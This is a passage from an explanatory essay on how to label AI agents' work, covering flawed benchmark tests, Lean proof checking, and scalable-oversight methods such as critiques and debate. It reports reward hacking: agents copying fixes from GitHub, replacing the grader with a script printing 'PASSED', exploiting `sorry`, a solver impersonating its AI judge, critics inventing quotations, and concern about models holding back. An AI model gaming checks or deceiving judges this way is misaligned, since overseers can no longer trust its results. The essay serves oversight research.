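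### Tests that people had already screened

SWE-Gym's tests had received little human checking, but the benchmarks' tests have similar faults. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks in 2024 and kept the best 500. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported a second review of 138 of the 500, which o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

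In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of how the programmer wrote the fix. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so any fix that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description had left out. One project's change had fixed three problems, but the description covered only one of them. Because OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, the 59.4% flaw rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. Even if the other 362 tasks had no flaws, 16% of the benchmark would be flawed.

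OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July after the audit mentioned earlier judged about 30% of its tasks broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken, while the engineers found 249. They differed most on tests that check too little. OpenAI reports that this was the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, but the agents' most common complaint for only 4.1%. An AI audit may therefore miss the faults that a reward-seeking model could exploit.

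*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) changed 391 tasks and discarded 89 to repair the same benchmark. Its total is higher than OpenAI's partly because it includes many defects in the grading software. One discarded task resembles the shop's. It required a new cache layer, but the tests covered only error cases, so a cache that stored and returned nothing would pass.

The agents could also get full marks without solving the task. With the internet available, one leading model passed 351 tasks by copying the project's own fix from GitHub, and it passed only 237 of them after the team blocked the site. The old grading software ran on the same virtual computer as the agent, so an agent could replace the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED". Dan and colleagues now cut off the internet while the agent works, then copy only its code changes to a fresh computer and run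 the tests there. A test can also be exposed before the agent starts work, because models train on public code. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 could recite the project's fix for one SWE-bench Verified task after seeing a fragment of the description.

The way a task is written affects how well tests can grade it. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, searched several benchmarks for tests that depend on a name or file location the agent has no way of knowing. Such tests affected a third or more of the tasks where the description was a set of release notes or a language model's summary, but almost none where people had screened the tasks or written them specifically for the tests. On one benchmark, parts of the work with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one.

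### What a test costs

Nearly all the cost of labeling with tests comes before the first label. If one of the shop's engineers spends a day writing new tests, that costs $960 at $120 an hour. If the owners use the tests on a single cache, the label costs almost as much as the $1,080 for a careful expert review. If they use them on 100 attempts an agent makes at the job during training, each label costs less than $10, plus a few cents of computing.

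Auditing the tests adds little to the cost of a label. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of their audit at $1.30 or more per task, excluding some of the GPT models' work. In their training runs the model attempted each task 20 times, so the audit added at least 6.5 cents to each label. About half of the audited tasks survived, which roughly doubles the cost per usable task but still leaves it very low. Human checks cost more. Dan and colleagues' 23 engineers spent 404 hours on 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours per task, which would cost $240 a task at the shop's rate.

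Unlike many test writers, the shop already has a working program to compare against, its old cache. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* describes a benchmark in which an agent rebuilds a program that it can run but not read. The benchmark's tests come from recording what the original program does. The shop could do the same by sending a month of recorded requests to both caches and comparing the answers. That would catch the expired sale price if the month included the end of a sale and the old cache handled it correctly. But a new cache that corrected one of the old cache's mistakes would also fail the comparison.

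### How a proof checker works

A proof avoids the problem of choosing cases. The best-known program for checking proofs is Lean, which Leo de Moura developed at Microsoft in 2013. Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and their proofs as code. It treats a statement as a data type and a proof as a value of that type, so checking a proof is like checking that a function meant to return a number does return one.

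*The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) introduces Lean with the theorem 2 = 2. The programmer writes the statement, and Lean displays it as a goal. Each step of the proof either closes the goal or replaces it with simpler ones, until none remain. The programmer can also write `sorry`, a placeholder that closes any goal without proving it. This is useful for unfinished work, but an agent could use it to cheat, so reviewers have Lean list every unproved assumption a theorem depends on.

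A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from earlier ones under a fixed set of logical rules. This is easier than coming up with the proof, which may depend on an idea that took years to find. A proof can also use anything in a shared library called Mathlib. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

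Even very long proofs are cheap to check by machine. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, timed two checkers on a proof of 17 million lines. One took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and the other took 28 minutes on 80. At a rental price of five cents per thread-hour, those checks would cost about 17 cents and $1.85. Compiling the original code takes more computing power, and Lean's own kernel is slower because it uses a single thread.

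The kernel can have bugs too, and Lean's developers published an account of one in August 2026. The usual protection is to run several independently written kernels, since a false proof would have to exploit a bug in each one. Two of the newer checkers come with a proof that, if standard set theory is consistent, they cannot accept a false theorem.

### The labour behind a proof

Until recently, writing a proof took so much work that few people would have considered doing it to get a label. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues finished proving that seL4, the core of an operating system, follows its specification. The program had about 8,700 lines of C code. The proof took roughly 20 person-years, of which 11 were specific to seL4 and the rest went into tools and libraries. Testing had found 16 bugs in the C code, and the verification work found another 144. The proof still assumed that the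 compiler and the hardware worked correctly.

If the shop's cache had 2,000 lines and needed the same effort per line as seL4, proving it correct would take two and a half years and cost about $600,000. An operating system is harder to verify than a cache, but even a tenth of that cost would be far too much for a week's work.

Mathematical proofs needed similar effort. After proving the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, Thomas Hales led the Flyspeck project to put the proof into a form a computer could check. By his account, it took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines.

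AI has shortened this work to days. Hales reports that in March 2026, the company Math Inc. formalised a proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions, about a week after announcing that it had finished the 8-dimensional case. The new proof also had about 500,000 lines, which the company later cut to 200,000. In September, Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with a proof of 13 million lines. These figures are calendar time and don't include the cost of computing. In each case the AI started from a proof that people had already written, whereas an agent that proves its own cache correct has to find the argument itself.

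### What people still had to check

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, so experts could not have reviewed it by reading.

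The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Machines confirmed that the code compiled, that it proved the formal statement and that every step was valid. People had to confirm that the formal statement really was the Riemann hypothesis, and they had done most of that work before the proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had published a formal statement in a refereed paper, and experts had examined the version in Mathlib. It takes up only a line or two of code:

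$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\neq 1,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

The condition $s \neq 1$ is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, while Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

The reviewers also had to make sure that none of the 17 million lines changed the meaning of a term in the statement. They wrote the statement in a separate file using only Mathlib's definitions, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Five days after the original release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a shorter version with about 76,000 lines. Its statements were identical, so nobody had to examine them again. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that six kernels accepted the shorter proof after a five-hour run.

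The statement was harder to check when OpenAI announced its AI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Mathlib had no statement of this result, so five experts had to decide whether the formal theorem meant what physicists mean. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, were still comparing its definitions with the standard ones. Later that month, Douglas and colleagues reported that the theorem OpenAI had offered as a test of its claim was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The machine had checked this theorem correctly, but the theorem was weaker than the one OpenAI had announced. Douglas and colleagues wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

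Other statements are even harder to read. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, discusses an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the AI proved the theorem, since a wrong definition would probably have made it false.

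This reasoning works only for statements that are too strong. Buzzard gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that does not exclude zero. That version is false, since $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so nobody will ever prove it. A statement that is too weak is still true and often easier to prove, and the kernel accepts its proof like any other. Of 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 in which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a developer who treated "checked in Lean" as a label for the main result would have been wrong for about 13% of the papers.

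### Proving things about software

An AI that has proved the Riemann hypothesis can presumably also prove many facts about a cache. The published success rates for software come from older models and mostly concern short programs. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave language models a formal specification and asked for a program with a proof that it was correct. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates many proof steps, but on only 27% in Lean. Today's models would almost certainly do much better.

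Writing the specification is a separate difficulty. In *VERINA* (2025), Ye and colleagues gave models a plain description of a short program and asked them to write the specification. The best model wrote one that was neither too weak nor too strict on only about half of the tasks. These were small textbook problems with known answers, and the shop's requirements are vaguer. Newer models have probably improved at this too, but developers still have no program that detects omissions in a specification as a kernel immediately detects a failed proof.

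Larger programs also contain much that nobody tries to prove. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a complete blogging website that is written entirely in Lean and passes its official test suites. The author proved a few properties, which Lean rechecks at every build, and says such an app can be "partly" correct by construction. The author describes most of the work as plain engineering that any language would need.

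### What the shop could specify

The owners might start with the rule that the cache never returns stale data. Let $P(x,t)$ be the correct price of product $x$ at time $t$, and $C(x,t)$ the price that the cache returns. The rule is then

$$C(x,t) = P(x,t) \quad \text{whenever the cache returns a price}$$

A cache that never returns anything satisfies this rule, just as the do-nothing cache passed the benchmark's tests. The owners therefore need a second rule requiring the cache to answer a reasonable share of requests.

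They also have to define $P$. An engineer might specify that the cache must discard a stored price whenever the price in the database changes. If the shop calculates sale prices from an end date, nothing in the database changes when the sale ends, so the agent could deliver a cache that provably meets the specification but shows expired sale prices forever. The correct specification uses the price that the customer should pay at that moment. To write it, the engineer has to remember that sales end, which would also have been enough to write a good test.

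Some of what the owners want has no formal definition. They could formally specify that pages load within 200 milliseconds under simulated traffic, but not that customers find the shop better. They could measure something else instead, such as the share of visitors who return, but on the day the agent finishes they couldn't use a test or proof to learn what visitors will do.

The table lists ten things that the owners might reasonably want and whether a machine could check each one on the first day.

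| What the owners want | Tests | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Prices are current | Chosen cases | Yes |
| Stock levels are at most a minute old | Chosen cases | Yes, if clocks and messages work as assumed |
| No customer sees another's data | Chosen cases | Yes |
| The cache stays within its memory limit | Chosen cases | Yes |
| The rest of the shop works as before | By comparison with the old cache | Too large to specify |
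| The shop recovers after a server crash | Chosen cases | Only for a simplified server |
| Pages load faster | Under simulated traffic | No |
| Engineers can maintain the code | No | No |
| The documentation is useful | No | No |
| Customers find the shop better | No | No |

Tests can check seven of the ten requirements and proofs about four. For a software job of this kind, a reasonable guess is that tests can settle 50% to 70% of what the owners want, and proofs 20% to 40%. The upper figures come from counting the rows, and the lower ones allow for requirements that nobody thinks to write down. The guess rests on a single invented example that gives every row equal weight, and a shop that cared mainly about correct prices would get much higher figures. METR found that maintainers would merge only about half of the patches that passed the tests, which also suggests that tests miss a good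 deal, though METR counted finished patches and not requirements. The share would be far smaller for a marketing plan, where a machine might check little besides the arithmetic.

Even partial checks can give strong labels of failure. Suppose the owners of a price cache stated that prices must be current. If a test finds an expired price, the cache has failed, however readable its code is. But a cache that passes every test and comes with a valid proof might still be impossible to maintain, so the owners would need other evidence before labelling it a success.

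## Using AI assistance to extend human judgement

Tests and proofs can't answer every question the shop's owners have. Only a person can judge, for example, whether engineers will be able to maintain the new cache. Having an engineer read the code for four hours costs $480 at the shop's rates. An AI assistant could do most of the reading and show the engineer the few places that need a decision.

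Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. Dario Amodei and colleagues named it in 2016 in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described it as the problem of training a system when fully evaluating its work takes too much time or effort to do often. Their example was a robot that cleans an office. The best measure of its work might be how satisfied the owner would be after inspecting the result for several hours, but no owner will do that after every cleaning. Training therefore relies on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and the developer has to make good use of the rare full inspections. Many researchers now also use the term for work that people can't judge reliably even when they have plenty of time.

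### Why an assistant can help

Finding a flaw is often harder than confirming one. Few people can see at a glance that 8,051 is not prime, but anyone who hears that it equals 83 × 97 can check the multiplication. Similarly, an assistant might search the shop's code for an hour and then tell the engineer to end a sale at noon and request the price at 12:01. If the cache returns the sale price, the engineer has confirmed the fault without having to trust the assistant.

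This advantage disappears when the engineer has no short piece of evidence to check. The criticism "This design will be hard to change next year" may be correct, but confirming it takes nearly as much expertise as making it. The engineer also has nothing to check when the assistant finds no problems, so assisted review, like testing, produces strong labels of failure more easily than strong labels of success.

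### Critiques

In the simplest procedure, one model does the task, and a second model reads the instructions and the finished work and lists possible faults, with evidence for each. The engineer checks whether each fault is real and whether it matters. If the second model lists five faults and each takes ten minutes to check, the review costs $100 instead of $480, but the engineer is relying on that model not to have missed any others.

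OpenAI researchers reported that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries (2022) and code (2024), although some critiques described flaws that weren't there. In the 2022 study, larger models wrote better critiques, but their own output was harder to critique.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured when a critic helps a judge, using a weaker AI model in place of the human judge. The tests used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles whose answers a program could check. A strong model answered each problem and argued for its answer, and the judge decided whether the answer was right. In the debate condition, a second copy of the strong model also told the judge whether it agreed. The score in the table gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The last two columns show how often the judge worked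 through the problem itself when its verdict was correct.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
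| gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Where critics helped, they cut the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed how often it rejected right ones. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made almost no difference. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and a simpler prompt halved the gain for the first pair. But before relying on a critic, a developer could easily check whether it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and whether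 the judge tests its objections.

### Splitting the work into parts

An engineer can also judge a long piece of work part by part. An AI system splits the claim that the cache is correct into smaller claims, and keeps splitting them until each is simple enough for a person to judge. The person must also confirm that the smaller claims together imply the cache is correct, because a list of claims can leave out a case just as a specification can.

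In 2021, OpenAI used AI assistance to help people judge summaries of novels. A model summarised short passages and then summarised the summaries until one was left, so people could judge each step without reading the book. About 5% of the final summaries were as good as human ones.

If each claim splits into $q$ parts at each of $d$ levels, people must judge $q^d$ small claims, which is 1,000 for ten parts and three levels. Debate lets people reach a verdict after looking at only one of them.

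### Debate and its guarantees

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. One model defends an answer, another attacks it, and training rewards whichever convinces a human judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a long code change. The critic says a function returns a wrong value. The code's author traces through the function, the critic disputes what one library call does, and the author cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the live system runs a different version. The human judge only has to look up which version is installed.

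The 2018 proposal included a proof for an idealised case. Suppose an answer rests on a million steps of computation. The defender describes the state of the computation at the halfway point, the critic says which half contains an error, and the two repeat this on that half. After about $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 20$ rounds, one step remains for the human to check. If the human judges this step correctly and both debaters have unlimited computing power, the human could settle any question in PSPACE with only quick checks. PSPACE covers every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

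Debaters have limited computation, and an honest one might need far more of it than a liar. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed a version of debate in which the honest side never needs much more computation than solving the problem would take. The defender writes out the whole argument, the critic points to one step, and people judge only that step. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. The method requires that the defender write an argument a patient person could have checked in full, and that both debaters predict human verdicts accurately.

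That fixed number can still be large when people disagree. In one example, a model reviewing research on caffeine predicts that 75% of people would call a certain study flawed, and the judge tests the prediction by asking many people. The number of ratings grows with $K^2$, where $K$ measures how far a small shift in people's answers can move the final result. With the constants in the published protocol, even $K = 1$ requires about 20 million ratings. Those constants were chosen for the proof, and a looser check needs far fewer ratings. About 70 are enough to test a claimed 75% to within ten percentage points.

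In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) again assumed debaters with unlimited computing power and asked how much of the transcript the judge has to read. If a circuit with $s$ logic gates can compute the answer, reading $\log_2 s + 3$ bits is enough, or 23 bits for a million gates. This count doesn't include the time a person needs to understand what those bits refer to.

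### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In 2020, after experiments with human debaters, Beth Barnes described the main obstacle to debate. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into parts so that neither side can tell which part is wrong. For example, a quick test can show both debaters that a very large number isn't prime, although neither can find its factors. The dishonest debater says that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that each range contains none. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which, and so loses.

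In prover-estimator debate, the protocol in the 2025 paper, the prover splits a claim into subclaims. The opponent, called the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true instead of choosing one to attack. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In each round the prover earns points for correctly predicting how the estimates are wrong, and in the last round a human judges one small claim. A prover that has hidden a flaw without knowing where it is can't tell which estimates are wrong, so it gains almost nothing.

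The protocol needs one human judgement per debate, but it accepts only stable arguments. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion may change with probability at most

$$\rho\,\epsilon$$

where a small $\rho$ means a stable argument. Suppose a model claims that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so $\rho$ is 4. If a conclusion needs all of its $q$ parts to be right, $\rho$ equals $q$, since an error in any part overturns it. The shop's prices are of this kind, because one forgotten case is enough to show a customer the wrong price. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a programmer could supply many overlapping tests, so that the argument doesn't depend on any one of them.

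The proof also guarantees an honest prover only a small average reward, at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ over $d$ levels. For $\rho = 4$ and five levels, that is 1/4,096, while the last round alone can be worth up to 1. Training might need very many debates, each judged by a human, before such a small advantage had much effect. The current version, from July 2026, corrects an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

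*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) explains the protocol to other researchers and leaves open how often real questions have stable arguments. Barnes replied that the mathematics was impressive but did not solve the original examples, because stability excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. Another reader asked what happens if the prover can locate the flaw and the estimator can't. Irving answered that the two must be the same model or very similar, because a stronger prover could hide things. He also accepted that a systematic bias in the human judges could break the method.

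*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimates with a simpler choice. The critic either wins the debate by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, or picks a subclaim at random using weights the protocol supplies. If the prover falsely claims that two-thirds of 99 papers support a conclusion, each random pick among the supposed supporters has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing a false one, and 11 picks give a 96% chance. If the prover claims that only 50 of the 99 do, the critic wins by pointing out that a single bad paper could reverse the result.

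Over three levels with $\rho = 4$, one run finds the lie with a probability of at least 1/64, and about 190 runs raise that to 95%. Checking every claim would mean checking $99^3$, or 970,299, claims. If the critic can predict human verdicts, it can do this search itself and bring one false claim to the judge, but otherwise each run needs a person. Each debater in this protocol does best by being honest, whatever the other does, which should make training more stable. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better without assumptions about how people judge.

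UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, considered every earlier protocol insufficient in some way. Even with a perfect protocol, a model could avoid trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) raises this problem and calls for evidence that the model is not holding back.

### Training with debate

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested debate in training at Google DeepMind. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the rewards. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved competition-style mathematics problems, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite voted eight times on whether each answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate runs, the same model also wrote critiques,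 for which its reward was the remaining share. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the solver learned to deceive the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 during training, and the solver's rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak of 74.7%, compared with peaks of 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The two-point gain is modest, but the stability is valuable because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has begun to fall.

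The critic also tried to exploit the judge. In early runs it won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply partly made up for the weaker judge. Instructing the critic to be honest had no lasting effect, because the rewards favoured attack. In a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, the solver's accuracy rose but the critic increasingly misled the judge. Kenton and colleagues think easier problems may explain part of the difference.

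Debate therefore helped AI judges stay accurate when a model trains to exploit them, which is what they most often fail to do. It also took more training steps and made the software more complicated. Nobody yet knows whether the benefit extends to questions without a definite answer, where a persuasive argument is harder to tell from a sound one.

### Debates before human judges

Debate has helped human judges, but they have remained unreliable. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments in which non-experts made 507 judgements in total. Each person chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic, such as mirror life, then read a debate and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, one defending each statement, and each had three turns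 of at most 100 words.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When one adviser argued for one answer, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A weighted vote among several judges did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. The benefit reportedly carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could also easily be due to chance.

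People who had read a debate still chose the wrong statement 42% of the time, which is far too often for a strong label. GPT-5.2, included as a weaker AI judge, was right 85% of the time before any debate and 90% after. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that could be chance. On these questions, a developer would get better labels by asking GPT-5.2 directly than by giving a non-expert a debate to read. An engineer who knows the shop's code would presumably do much better than a non-expert, but the study did not test experts.

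*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate beats a single adviser for claims about COVID-19, especially among judges who already accepted the scientific consensus. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models persuade best when they argue for what they believe, which favours the truth if their beliefs are right. But they sometimes wrote higher-quality arguments for the side they didn't believe.

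Earlier experiments had been more encouraging. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra suggested testing oversight on tasks where a model is more capable than non-experts but experts can still mark the results. This design is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts. Samuel Bowman and colleagues tried it in 2022 and found that people who could chat with an unreliable assistant did better than either the assistant or the people alone. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without a debate, partly because the debaters could quote the hidden story. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found weaker and more mixed results that year when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. These results are more relevant to engineers who review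 a cache, since they can already open every file.

Oversight also gets harder as the gap in ability widens. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues studied debate and three other games in which a weaker model oversees a stronger one. They measured ability with chess-style Elo ratings and allowed a chain of overseers, each supervising a slightly stronger one. At a gap of 400 points, where the stronger model would win about ten of eleven comparisons, oversight succeeded about 52% of the time in debate and 9–14% of the time in the other games, and these rates fell further at larger gaps.

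### Judges that run the work

An AI judge that only reads code cannot know what the code does when it runs. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews judges that gather their own evidence by running programs, opening files or searching the web. Such a judge could start the shop's cache, end a sale and request the price. The lenient judges in *OSReward*, by contrast, relied heavily on the agent's own account of its work. The survey compared five active judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. The benchmarks mostly tested agreement with people's preferences, so the results may understate the value of finding missing evidence.

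*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a study from the AI company Hosho, tested what happens when that evidence is missing. In one example, an assistant received three passages about building costs and answered that they did not give the average cost of adding a second floor. A judge that saw only the answer approved it three times. When the same judge also saw the passages, it noticed that one gave a price per square foot.

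On one set of claims, three judges averaged 57–59% accuracy on sound and faulty text without the source and 78–80% with it. Guessing would score 50%. Paying 10 to 17 times as much for a better judge did not make up for not having the source. On another set, the judge kept 98% of its ability to find errors when given only the most relevant 11% of the source.

Feedback from an uninformed judge could make work worse. Kumar and colleagues asked a model to revise its answers to tasks with strict instructions, using comments from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions. The share of requirements the model met fell from 84% to 70%. The share rose to 87% when they told the model to revise without any comments, and to 90% when they gave it an accurate list of the failures. A critic in the shop therefore needs to see the owners' request and a record of how sales work, as well as the code.

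### A reward read from inside the model

Judges that search for evidence are expensive to use at every training step. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) describe a project at the interpretability company Goodfire to train Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, to make fewer false claims in long answers. They estimated that using Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search as the judge for 300 steps would have cost about $344,000, or $1,150 a step. The team instead spent about $3,800, or $13 a step, on a different kind of reward.

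Gemini labelled claims as supported or false, and the team trained probes to predict those labels from Gemma's internal activity. Probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma could keep, retract or correct it, and other probes scored the result. The team ran these scoring probes on a frozen copy of Gemma so that training couldn't alter the activity they read. The $3,800 covers computing the rewards but not Gemini's labels.

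The complete system made 58% fewer false claims. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the trained model making fewer on its own. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which led it to make fewer false claims afterwards, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. In use, about 85% of the claims the probes flagged were false, but the probes caught only 56% of all false claims. They still beat Gemma's own written scores by nearly 15 points at choosing among 256 possible corrections, so Gemma's internal activity held information that was missing from its written scores.

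The comparison with Gemini covers only price. The researchers report no model trained directly on Gemini's verdicts, so nobody knows what accuracy the extra $340,000 would have bought. Gemini also graded the final results. The team checked many verdicts by hand, but a consistent Gemini error could have passed from the labels to the probes and then been counted as a success.

### Circularity

Whichever method of assistance they use, researchers can only show that assisted labels are good by comparing them with better ones. Kenton and colleagues had the answers to their mathematics problems, and Carro and colleagues knew which statements were true, but there is no answer key for a week's work on a cache. The assistant may also make the same errors as the model it checks, especially if both are copies of the same model.

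Suppose 20% of caches have a serious flaw and a critic catches 70% of those flaws. If the critic reports nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to 7%. If the critic shares the agent's blind spots and so can't see half of the flaws, it catches only 35%, and the chance of a flaw after a clean report is 14%. Elasky and colleagues found that critics approved wrong answers more often than they invented objections. Using a different model as the critic might help. But prover-estimator debate requires similar debaters so that neither can deliberately hide a flaw from the other, and this similarity makes shared mistakes more likely.

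The best reply is that people can use the assistant without trusting it. They can check the evidence for each alleged flaw, so a false claim wastes time but need not produce a wrong label. Developers can measure how many flaws the assistant misses by planting faults in finished work, or by using problems with known answers. They can then choose some real episodes at random and get a slower verdict on each, such as a full review by engineers who haven't seen the AI's comments, or three months of use. Measuring the assistant's error rate this way takes far fewer strong labels than labelling every episode would.

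This reply works well for flaws that a person can recognise once someone points them out. It is weaker for flaws that neither the assistant nor the person would recognise, because developers can plant only the flaws they think of, and success on mathematics may not carry over to software design. Three months of real use can expose some of these unrecognised flaws, so a developer would still need some slow verdicts from real use after every model update.

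## How many strong labels are needed and which episodes should get them

At $100 each, strong labels for 100,000 training episodes cost $10 million, while labels for 1,000 cost $100,000. The number a developer needs depends on whether they want to train a model, measure how often it fails, or find particular failures.

### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how to divide a fixed budget between weak and strong labels. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B to judge whether answers to common-sense questions were right. The strong labels were the correct answers, at a notional price of $1 each, and the weak labels came from a much smaller model, at 10 cents each. They trained Llama on the weak labels first and then on the strong ones. The table gives the best result for each budget; guessing would score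 50%.

| Budget | Best share of weak labels | Accuracy | Accuracy with two examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% | 63% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% | 75% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% | 84% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% | 88% |

With a small budget, weak labels did best because 65 strong ones were too few to teach the task. With a large budget, the weak labels' errors limited accuracy, so strong labels alone did best. At budgets in between, a mixture did best. At $257, nine in ten labels in the best mixture were weak, so roughly half the money went to each kind. At $1,025, only about 4% of the money went to weak labels.

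Mallen and Belrose also tried using the strong labels on the questions where the model's predictions were least certain after the first stage. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% with a budget of $257 and made no difference at the other budgets. Two points is about the size of the variation between runs, so choosing questions this way helped little, if at all.

Larger models needed fewer labels. On a broad test of knowledge, 256 to 1,024 strong labels brought out most of Llama-3 70B's knowledge, but not reliably the 8B model's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with only ten labels. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service differs from their own and GPT-4o-mini may already have been good at such questions. The result is still encouraging, since the largest models most need checking. But the labels in this experiment were only needed to train a model to use the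 right part of its existing knowledge. A model that hasn't learned what makes a cache maintainable would need many more.

### Learning more than the labels contain

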